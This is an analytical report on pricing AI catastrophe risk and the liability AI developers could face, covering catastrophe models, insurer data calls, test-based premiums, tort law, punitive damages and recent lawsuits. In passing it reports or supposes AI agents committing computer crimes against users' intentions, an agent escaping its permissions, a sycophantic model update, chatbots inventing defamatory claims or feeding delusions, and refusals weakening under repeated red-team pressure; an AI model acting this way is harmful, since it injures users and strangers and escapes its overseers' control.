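A catastrophe modeler starts with an event, such as a week-long failure of a large cloud provider. The modeler then works out which firms depend on that provider, estimates what each would lose, and adds up the losses. Finally, the modeler assigns the event a probability and plots the total as one point on a curve that shows how likely losses of each size are.

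Cyber insurers have used such scenarios for years. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) reported results for a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio, in which a large loss of data at a cloud provider would cost insurers $22.2 billion. The most expensive scenario was widespread data loss from a leading operating system provider, which the researchers expected less than once in 300 years. Carrier Management (2019), describing the same study, put the loss from a 1-in-200-year event at more than $16 billion.

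Business interruption made up 94.4 percent of insured costs in the operating system scenario and 92 percent in a long cloud outage. The estimates therefore depend mainly on how long the systems stay down and how much income each firm loses per day. Firms usually buy their own insurance for that income, so most of the $22.2 billion would be first-party claims. The share that the cloud provider would owe in damages has to be calculated separately.

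More recent work also begins with cyber events. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) models a ransomware attack on an email provider, another on an operating system, and the mass revocation of the digital certificates that computers use to verify one another. An AI agent could conceivably cause any of these. But in July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging modeling firms such as Moody's and Verisk to start developing formal AI scenarios, with loss estimates for a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 year.

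Their own estimate of $100 billion in direct damages and several trillion dollars of lost American GDP is less developed than the cyber scenarios. They do not derive the $100 billion from a particular event or estimate its probability, and they leave detailed scenarios to future research. The $100 billion figure is not outlandish, though. They cite estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a faulty software update, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

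Loss estimates in the trillions of dollars depend on much stronger assumptions. They count the total shortfall in GDP over five years compared with a forecast without the disaster. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so a shortfall of 2 percent in each of the five years would come to $3 trillion. Trout and colleagues suggest that such a slowdown would happen because insurers would withdraw cover for AI, businesses would stop adopting it, regulators would impose tighter restrictions and investors would pull out. They also cite two older scenarios from Cambridge University's Centre for Risk Studies, including one written with Lloyd's about a cyberattack on the American power grid.

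Their main historical example is the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which terrorism cover disappeared and construction projects stalled. In 2026 dollars, they estimate $14 billion in loss of life and $42 billion in property losses. Their total, including lost output, is about $150 billion, or about 2.7 times the direct loss. For COVID-19, they estimate more than $10 trillion in health losses and about $20 trillion overall, a multiple of no more than two. If $100 billion of damage from an AI disaster led to $3 trillion of lost GDP, the multiple would be 30. These totals do not all measure the same thing, but that does not explain such a large difference between the multiples.

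A higher multiple is possible because the economy now depends so much on AI. They cite an estimate that AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, so a collapse in confidence could spread widely. But they also say that disappointing profits could cause such a collapse without any accident. Much of the multi-trillion figure would then reflect the fragility of an investment boom, so it would be wrong to count that part as harm caused by a developer's model.

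PYMNTS reported that some people in the insurance industry consider the paper's warnings exaggerated and a way to sell new AI cover. That criticism is more plausible for the lost GDP than for the direct damages. The $100 billion in direct damages is also more useful for estimating uninsured liability, since courts would be unlikely to make a developer pay for a recession.

Mature catastrophe models can estimate an average annual loss, but nobody can calculate one for AI from a scenario that has no probability. For natural disasters, Verisk's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (2026) averages insured losses across good and bad years. Its figure is about 16 percent above the $148 billion that Swiss Re Institute expects for 2026.

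### Asking insurers and experts

In 2001, insurers knew as little about the cost of large terrorist attacks as they now know about AI catastrophes. A 2002 federal law created a program in which the government shares losses from such attacks with insurers, and the Treasury now collects data from those insurers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe this annual "data call" and propose a version for AI.

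In part of the data call, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost. Each year's call has had a new scenario (Federal Register, 2026). In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centers in Virginia, while others launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected, and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours.

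Each insurer identifies which of its policies would pay, estimates the claims, and calculates how much it and the government would each owe. According to the U.S. Treasury, the insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its eligible premiums from the previous year. It then pays 20 percent of the remaining losses, and the government pays the other 80 percent if losses across the industry exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums and $500 million of claims would pay $260 million, and the government would pay $240 million. A contractor combines the estimates and removes the insurers' names before the Treasury sees them.

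Carpenter and colleagues put the response rate to Treasury's terrorism insurance data call at 90 percent or above among relevant insurers. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but those with very little eligible business, and more than 700 companies took part that year. By comparison, 57 firms took part in Lloyd's own scenario exercises in 2023. However, not every insurer that responds to the data call estimates losses. PolicyRisk's *Insurers, Time to Report Your 2025 Terrorism Coverage Data to Treasury* (2026) says that small insurers complete a form without the scenario questions.

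The exercise put losses from one modeled attack on nuclear power plants at more than $240 billion, well over the program's $100 billion annual cap on combined payments by insurers and government. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Trout and colleagues suggest a smaller first step, having the Treasury choose an AI-enabled attack as one year's scenario.

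The strongest objection to copying the data call is that each scenario is so specific. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe might spread worldwide and set off others, which a question about a few buildings in Virginia does not prepare anyone for. They reply that a bioweapon or cyberattack causes familiar types of damage whether or not AI is involved, so insurers can reuse what they learn from one scenario in the next. This is a good argument about the size of losses, but it does not help estimate their likelihood, because the data call asks insurers to assume the attack has happened.

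Every insurer also works from the same assumptions, so comparing hundreds of their answers cannot reveal that an assumption is wrong. If business interruption made up most of the cloud losses, as it did in the 2019 study, extending the assumed outage from 168 hours to two weeks could nearly double them. The assumed length of the outage may therefore affect the loss estimate more than anything the insurers calculate.

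Insurers also report what their policies would pay, so their totals leave out harm that no policy covers. An AI data call would help establish how much cover exists, but someone else would have to estimate the full harm. The data call would also have to handle silent cover carefully. U.S. Treasury's *Instructions for Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) 2026 Data Call* (2026) tells captive insurers to leave silent cyber policies out of the worksheet on cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues say that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, so a similar rule in an AI data call would exclude nearly all of that exposure.

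Researchers can also question individual experts. In a structured elicitation, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The organizers often include questions whose answers they already know, and give less weight to experts who do badly on them. This can work well for estimating the cost of restoring a corrupted database, for example, because similar repairs have happened many times. Experts can also split a catastrophe into steps and answer a question about each, such as whether an AI agent could get into a power company's network and how long the power would stay off. Their answers then show which step they disagree about.

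Expert elicitation cannot confirm a very small probability. Suppose ten experts put the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident at 0.1 percent and an eleventh puts it at 10 percent. The median answer is 0.1 percent, which gives an expected loss of $100 million a year, while the mean is 1 percent, which gives $1 billion. Experience would not quickly show which figure is closer, because the chance of a decade without an accident is 99 percent if the yearly probability is 0.1 percent and 90 percent if it is 1 percent.

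Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, because insurers in the 1970s estimated the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy from very little data. They credit much of this to on-site inspections and specialist engineers. But reactors were easier to assess, because an engineer's knowledge of them probably stayed current for at least a decade. Trout and colleagues roughly estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents.

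### Using performance tests as loss data

An insurer that lacks useful claims data can run the AI system thousands of times and count the failures. Trout and colleagues propose using the results in a formula like this one:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, which the insurer can estimate from past incidents or from similar mistakes by human employees. Probability is the failure rate in tests that imitate normal use. Exposure is how much the customer uses the system, ideally measured from usage records, since two companies with the same revenue may use AI very differently in amount. The other factors adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the industry where it is used, and accumulation risk.

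In a hypothetical example, a delivery company's AI agent routes a million parcels a year. In 10,000 test runs, the agent sends 20 parcels to the wrong place, a failure rate of 0.2 percent, and each mistake costs the company $50 in compensation. The expected loss is 2,000 × $50, or $100,000 a year. Multiplying by invented factors of 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the industry and 1.25 for accumulation raises this to $135,000. Adding a profit margin of 10 percent of the premium brings the premium to $150,000. The tests support the $100,000 estimate if they resemble real deliveries, but the three factors are largely matters of judgment.

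The test is more specific than industry-wide claims data because it measures this agent, with its own instructions and safeguards. Two companies can build agents on the same model and have very different failure rates. The insurer can also repeat the test whenever the system changes.

Tests are far less useful for rare failures. If the delivery agent makes no mistakes in 10,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because an agent with that rate would complete all 10,000 runs without a mistake about 5 percent of the time. At a million parcels a year, that rate would produce 300 mistakes, which is tolerable at $50 each. To show with the same confidence that a $1 billion failure occurs no more than once in a billion tasks, an insurer would need about three billion clean runs.

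Insurers can instead hire specialists to try to make the system fail, which is called red teaming. This is better at establishing a lower bound on the worst case, although Trout and colleagues argue that it puts an upper bound on severity. If red teamers get an agent to leak 10,000 customer records, the worst case is at least that bad, but if they fail, a more patient attacker may still succeed. Trout and colleagues themselves warn that a system that refuses a harmful request at first often becomes less firm by the tenth exchange. Most red teaming also examines one agent at a time. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than fifty people in the world work full-time on failures that emerge when many agents interact, which could cause very large losses.

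It is also unclear how well test scores predict claims. Trout and colleagues argue that careful underwriting reduces losses, and cite as evidence that the best quarter of American cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average. But they define the best quarter as the insurers with the lowest payouts relative to premiums, so a gap would appear even if the differences were pure luck. A better study would score policyholders first and compare their claims later. Independent evidence would be especially useful because Trout's employer maintains a testing standard for AI agents.

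The best argument for tests is that claims data go out of date quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months, and valuable claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. At that rate, tasks would become 64 times longer in two years. An insurer with two-year-old claims would be using good data about agents that did short jobs under close supervision to price coverage for agents that work alone for hours.

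One new model can also change the risk for everyone. With access to Mythos, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025, or about twenty times the 2025 monthly average. Mozilla used the model for defense, but if an attacker had similar abilities, the cyber losses of 2025 would be a poor guide to those of 2026. Past losses can also overstate future ones, because developers patch flaws quickly and replace old models every few months.

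Tests go out of date for the same reason. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering, then withdrew it a week later. An insurer that had tested a customer's system before the update would not have known how it behaved that week. Some standards now require quarterly tests, which help with gradual change but could still miss an episode this short.

### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

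| Method | Frequent small losses | Rare large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | Show whether failures are becoming more common, but usually lack costs | Say very little, because the worst events have not happened |
| Catastrophe scenarios | Add little to claims data | Give a size for a described event, often without a reliable probability |
| Insurer data call | Adds little to claims data | Gives the insured part of a described loss |
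| Expert elicitation | Useful where similar losses have occurred | Shows the range of opinion, but nobody can check the probabilities |
| Performance tests | Give current failure rates for a particular system | Can show that a failure is possible, but not how rare it is |

An insurer can estimate small losses by multiplying the AI system's failure rate in tests by the customer's usage and by the cost of similar mistakes. The estimate may be wrong at first, but after a year of claims the insurer can measure the error and correct the price.

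For large losses, an analyst has to take the size from a scenario and the probability from experts, and a mistake in either could go unnoticed until the accident happens. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident costing more than $1 billion. If experts put the yearly chance of one costing more than $100 billion at 1 in 100,000, the tail index is 1.5. If they put it at 1 in 10,000, the index is 1, and expected uninsured liability is infinite unless damages have a ceiling. None of these methods can reliably distinguish those two probabilities, so any estimate for a frontier developer should include results for both.

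## How harm is turned into damages a developer owes

Uninsured liability depends on the damages a court would award, which are usually much smaller than an economist's estimate of the harm. The economist tries to count every loss from an AI accident, but a court counts only the losses of people who sue, values those losses by its own rules, and orders a developer to pay only if the plaintiffs show that it was legally responsible.

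### The price of a death

Government economists put a price on safety with the value of a statistical life, the amount that a group of people would together pay to prevent one death among them. Suppose a road barrier cuts each of 100,000 drivers' risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, so it prevents one death on average. If each driver would pay $142 for it, the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation gives that as the current figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for prices and incomes, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Economists infer such amounts from behavior, such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs.

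Most American wrongful-death statutes compensate the survivors for what they lost, rather than the dead person for the loss of life. If a 40-year-old earned $60,000 a year and spent $18,000 of it on herself, her family loses $42,000 a year, which over 25 years is worth about $730,000 today at a 3 percent discount rate. Many states add a sum for lost companionship. If she had been retired with no dependents, the financial loss might be close to zero, though the Department of Transportation would still use its $14.2 million value of a statistical life.

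Juries can also award far more than the value of a statistical life. In 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Florida, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. A Miami jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and set its compensatory damages at about $43 million, according to an Electrek report relayed in 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If $43 million was a third of the loss, the jury valued one death and one serious injury at about $130 million. Because a developer might owe more or less than the statistical value, an analyst would do better to start from awards in the courts where the victims are likely to sue.

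### Taking apart the $16 trillion pandemic

*The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) estimates what the pandemic would cost the United States, and its figure is the best-known price for a recent catastrophe. Analysts who worry that AI could help someone build a pathogen might be tempted to use that figure as a measure of liability. *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"* gives the arithmetic for each of the estimate's four parts.

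| Part | Cost ($ trillion) | Calculation | Could a court award it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 7.6 | Difference between GDP forecasts made before and after the outbreak, to 2030 | Very little of it |
| Premature deaths | 4.4 | 625,000 deaths × $7 million | Yes, but by the survivors' losses |
| Long-term illness | 2.6 | 3.2 million survivors of severe disease × one third × 35% of $7 million | Yes, where a patient can prove the cause |
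| Mental ill health | 1.6 | 79 million people × $20,000 for one year | Mostly not |

Only the deaths and long-term illness, about $6.9 trillion or 43 percent of the total, are harms that courts regularly compensate, and courts would value them differently. If courts awarded an average of $2 million per death, an invented figure, the $4.4 trillion for deaths would shrink to $1.25 trillion. Cutler and Summers' estimate also depends on the value assigned to a life. They chose $7 million to be cautious, but the Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million would have put the deaths at $7.25 trillion.

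Eighteen months later, IFP's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) used better data and again estimated the total at about $16 trillion, within a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. But the components had changed a lot. Lost output was only $1.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion, because the economy had recovered faster than forecasters expected, while the estimate for mental harm had risen to between $2.3 trillion and $6.3 trillion. IFP also added the cost of disrupted schooling. Deaths and chronic illness together accounted for $4.1 trillion to $9.4 trillion. Two estimates can have the same total social cost and still imply very different damages.

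### Losses that courts leave out

Most lost output is purely economic loss, meaning financial loss to someone who suffered no injury or property damage. American courts generally refuse to award damages for it in negligence cases. If a blackout wrecks a factory's machines, the factory can claim for the machines and usually for the income it loses while replacing them, but a café across the road that had no customers that week usually gets nothing. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California applied this rule to businesses that lost trade after the Aliso Canyon gas leak drove residents out of part of Los Angeles.

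Judges worry that without such a rule, one careless act could make a defendant liable to almost everyone in a region. There is also an economic argument for the rule, since sales that one café loses often go to another. But if an AI accident stops business across a whole country, no other café gains, and the rule leaves a real gap in liability. Under the rule, recovery also depends on whether corrupted records count as damaged property, and American courts have disagreed about this. If they do count, the 400 firms in the earlier example can claim for their repairs and some of their lost sales. If they do not, most of the $2 billion loss might be unrecoverable in negligence.

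Institutions that bear the costs of other people's injuries can also fail to recover those costs in court. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies over children's mental health. A hospital system or city that spent heavily after an AI accident could face similar difficulties.

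Mental harm is easier to claim if it follows a physical injury. A plaintiff with no physical injury must usually have been in immediate danger or have seen a close relative hurt. Cutler and Summers estimate that 79 million Americans developed anxiety or depression during the pandemic. Most of them would not meet either condition, and few could show that the pandemic, rather than a divorce or a lost job, caused their symptoms.

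For the very largest harms, the money values stop making sense. At $14.2 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be valued at $4.8 quadrillion, roughly 160 times the country's annual output. The method only works for small changes in risk, because a driver who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death cannot pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death. And if a catastrophe kills most of the potential plaintiffs or destroys the courts, most of the damages could not be collected.

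### Fault, defects and causes

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused a loss that the law recognizes. OpenAI is contesting duty in suits in a California federal court over one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history. It argues that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If the court finds no duty on any theory, OpenAI will owe no negligence damages, regardless of how many people died.

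A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable care. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If $20 million of extra testing would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, the testing prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, and a developer that skips it is probably negligent. But a developer that does the testing still creates $50 million of expected harm a year, and it owes nothing in negligence for that harm.

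Strict liability would make the developer pay for that remaining harm too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for it in *Your AI Breaks It?* by comparing AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, who must pay for the injuries they cause even if they were careful. The rule applies to activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous even with care. Whether frontier AI qualifies depends on how a court describes the activity. Using a chatbot is about as common as driving, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Some proposals would combine strict liability with a cap on damages.

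Product liability lies between the two. A plaintiff must show that a product was defective, for example because its design was unreasonably dangerous or its warnings were inadequate, and injured bystanders can generally sue as well as buyers. AI companies dispute that they sell a product. OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT could not be considered one, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In 2025, a different Florida federal judge had allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned its app's design. The ruling came early in the case and did not establish that the app was defective.

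Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and alleged that ChatGPT had given him detailed instructions. OpenAI replied that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death and that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). A jury may have to decide what he would have done if the chatbot had behaved differently.

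Civil courts normally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so damages can jump from nothing to the full amount once the probability of causation passes 50 percent. Suppose 1,000 people suffer identical losses, a developer's model caused 40 percent of them, and nobody can tell which. Each plaintiff can show only a 40 percent chance that the model caused their loss, so every claim fails and the developer pays nothing for the 400 losses its model caused. If the model had caused 60 percent of the losses, all 1,000 plaintiffs might win.

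When several parties share the blame, a jury may divide it among them, as in the Tesla case. Some states make each defendant pay only its own percentage, while others let the plaintiff collect the whole sum from any defendant, at least for some kinds of loss. Under the second rule, a rich developer could have to pay the share of a customer who has no money.

### Crimes, contracts and Section 230

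When a person uses an AI system to commit a crime, the developer can argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. Courts are less likely to accept this argument if the crime was foreseeable and the defendant made it easier. OpenAI has used this defense against suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that survivors and victims' families amended their claims, and that OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss those too.

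The defense is much weaker when an AI agent does the damage without any human intending it. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, mainly over allegedly false safety claims. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also objected to agents committing computer crimes against their users' intentions, and Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Penalties that a state wins do not necessarily go to anyone the agents harmed.

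Contracts can limit what a developer owes its customers. A business agreement might cap damages at one year's fees, so a customer that pays $2 million a year and loses $200 million could recover only 1 percent of its loss. The cap does not bind a stranger who never agreed to it, so a developer has difficulty limiting its liability for third-party harm in advance. It can, however, make customers promise to reimburse it for strangers' claims. Even against a company's own users, terms of service may offer limited protection. OpenAI has pointed out that its terms forbade Raine from seeking advice on self-harm, but the family's lawyer called it amazing to blame a boy for using the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".

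Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A search engine that links to a defamatory article can normally rely on it. The developer of an AI system that writes the false statement itself has a weaker defense, because the statement may not count as information from someone else. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) described a suit by a Utah man who says that Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, invented sex crime allegations against him that appeared nowhere else online. Section 230 also has little bearing on a claim that an AI agent deleted a stranger's files, since that claim is about what the agent did rather than anything it published.

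Other countries have no Section 230. A Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). A developer with users worldwide therefore faces different liability rules in each country, and an estimate based only on American law could be too low.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

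All of these rules apply after an accident, which is too late for the worst accidents. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Because a developer could not pay the damages for such a catastrophe, Weil proposes that courts charge for the risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that reveals it.

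The core of the calculation is:

punitive damages = *N* × (*C* / *T*)

Here *N* is the expected uninsurable harm the developer created by deploying the system, *C* is the compensatory damages in the case before the court, and *T* is the total compensatory damages the developer could have expected to pay across all cases. Suppose a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $5 billion, and *T* was $500 million. A plaintiff whose losses were $100 million, a fifth of *T*, would receive a fifth of *N*, or $1 billion, in addition to the $100 million in compensatory damages.

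Under this formula, having fewer small accidents doesn't by itself reduce the punitive damages a developer expects to pay, as Weil describes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. If the developer halves its small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, *T* falls to $250 million, but each remaining accident carries twice the punitive damages, so the expected total is still $5 billion. The developer can reduce that total only by reducing *N* or by eliminating compensable accidents altogether.

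That last exception is a serious problem because a developer could suppress the minor failures that would have served as warnings and leave the catastrophic risk almost unchanged. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that the formula should depend heavily on elasticity, meaning how far the uninsurable risk falls when developers reduce the harm in the case. A case in which an agent escapes its permissions and robs a bank would get a high weight, because the precautions against that would probably also help against something worse, while a case about a chatbot that invents a refund policy would get a low one. With a weight of 0.2, the punitive damages in the example fall from $1 billion to $200 million.

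Someone also has to estimate *N*. Weil thinks juries can estimate *C*, as they already do in ordinary cases, and that *T* should not be too difficult. But experts who disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 would differ tenfold on the punitive damages.

American law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and the award in the example is ten times. In 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, which makes it hard to defend an award based on harm that nobody has suffered yet. Weil accepts that current law greatly limits punitive damages and wants legislatures or courts to change it. His proposal therefore should not go into an estimate of what developers owe now. If it became law, it could increase uninsured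 liability sharply, because many states restrict insurance for punitive damages.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung doubt that AI governance should rely so much on lawsuits. They see tort law, the law of civil wrongs, as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. This is a good argument about incentives, provided that a warning accident comes first. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, punitive damages, like compensation, would come only after it.

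### Sums claimed, awarded and settled

Insurers count even the developer's own users as third parties. In the strict sense, a third party is someone who neither used the system nor had a contract with the developer. Headlines tend to mix the two meanings, and also to mix the sums plaintiffs demand with the sums defendants have agreed to pay.

| Case | Third party in the strict sense? | Sum | Kind of sum | Latest reported stage |
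|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | No, the victim was a user | Undisclosed | Settled | Agreement in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | No, the victim was a user | Not stated | Claimed | OpenAI denies liability |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Yes | At least $110 million | Claimed | Plaintiff's demand, with no finding behind it |
| Tesla Autopilot crash | Yes | $243 million | Awarded by a jury | On appeal in November 2026 |
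| Authors v. Anthropic | Yes, but no AI accident | $1.5 billion | Settled | Final approval in July 2026 |

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. The company, its two founders and Google settled her case and four others, as Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms are secret, so insurers cannot see how much was paid in one of the first American settlements over a death linked to a chatbot. Companies have the most reason to settle the strongest claims quietly, so the sums that become public may be unrepresentative. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

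Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is a clear example of a stranger harmed by an AI system. Bensinger reports in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI search results falsely said the company had settled with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. The company's loss is financial, but defamation law allows claims for lost business that negligence law would often reject. However, a false statement does little compensable damage if nobody believes it. In an earlier American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court dismissed the claim, partly because the journalist had not believed the chatbot and had soon confirmed that the story was false.

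The murder of Suzanne Adams led to another claim on behalf of a third party. Her son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions about her. Her estate is suing OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate is suing in a federal one. In April 2026 a federal judge let both cases continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge noted that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. One event can therefore lead to claims on behalf of both a user and a third party, with different defenses against each.

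The Tesla verdict is the only jury award in the table. Of the $243 million, $200 million was punitive and about $43 million was compensatory. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and wants the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and argue that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, which would reduce the total to at most about $172 million. The case shows that a jury can make a technology company pay third parties for a user's mistake, but a verdict about a car's driver-assistance system is weak evidence of how juries would treat a frontier model.

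Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the largest sum but the least relevant to accidents, because the company would have owed money for downloading pirated books even if its models had never harmed anybody. Authors and publishers will receive about $3,000 for each eligible work, and about 350 authors opted out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* put the potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

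Copyright law lets owners claim from $750 per work up to $150,000 for willful infringement, without proving any loss. For the roughly 500,000 works covered by the $1.5 billion settlement, damages could range from $375 million to $75 billion, so a total in the hundreds of billions would require many more books. The settlement equals the expected loss from a 2 percent chance of owing $75 billion. A developer's uninsured liability can depend as much on its willingness to risk a trial as on the harm it caused.

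### One blackout, from social cost to the developer's bill

In this invented example, a power company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier developer's model, to balance its grid. During a winter storm, the agent shuts the grid down for four days. The cold kills 200 people and seriously injures 2,000. Frozen pipes burst across the region, and businesses close.

An economist values the deaths at $14.2 million each and the injuries at $1 million each, for a total of $4.84 billion. Property damage is $1.5 billion, of which $0.6 billion is the power company's own equipment. Businesses with no physical damage lose $6 billion in income. Another 100,000 people suffer three months of anxiety, which costs $0.5 billion at Cutler and Summers's rate of $20,000 a year. The total social cost is $12.84 billion.

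| Step | Removed ($bn) | Left ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Total social cost | | 12.84 |
| Courts award an average of $4 million per death | 2.04 | 10.80 |
| Courts award an average of $0.6 million per injury | 0.80 | 10.00 |
| Purely economic loss is not recoverable | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Nor is anxiety without physical injury | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| A third of the injured cannot prove the cause | 0.40 | 3.10 |
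| The jury puts 60 percent of the fault on the power company | 1.86 | 1.24 |
| A contract caps the power company's own claim at $0.1 billion | 0.14 | 1.10 |

The compensable damages are $3.1 billion, and the developer owes $1.1 billion, less than 9 percent of the social cost. The rule on purely economic loss excludes more than the victims can still claim after it is applied. If a legislature abolished only that rule, and nothing else changed, the developer would owe another $2.4 billion (40 percent of $6 billion), for a total of $3.5 billion. The contract has a much smaller effect because it affects only one claimant.

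Other facts would change what the developer owes just as much. If a criminal had tricked the agent into shutting down the grid, the jury might put only 10 percent of the fault on the developer, which would then owe $0.31 billion. If the power company had gone bankrupt in a state that lets victims collect everything from one defendant, the developer could owe the strangers their full $2.5 billion and the power company's estate another $0.1 billion. Punitive damages at Florida's limit of three times the strangers' $1 billion award could add as much as $3 billion to the original $1.1 billion.

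All this assumes that the plaintiffs win. If they have an even chance of proving the developer negligent, the developer will owe either $1.1 billion or nothing. With $0.5 billion of insurance, its uninsured liability would average $0.3 billion.

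## How other hazardous industries set required cover

In the blackout example, the developer could owe $1.1 billion but held $0.5 billion of insurance. Regulators of other dangerous industries have had to decide how much cover is enough and set that amount in law. American nuclear power is the most useful precedent, because economists have also tried to estimate the cost of the damage that its required cover would not pay for.

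### Nuclear power: two layers and a cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability to the public for an accident and requires reactor owners to arrange cover up to that cap in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site must carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to $158.0 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total. A 5 percent surcharge brings the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap.

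Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims could wait more than six years for all of the money. A federal court must also approve a plan for dividing the money before payments exceed 15 percent of the pool, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. For damages above the cap, victims depend on Congress, which has committed to consider further relief but has not specified where the funds would come from.

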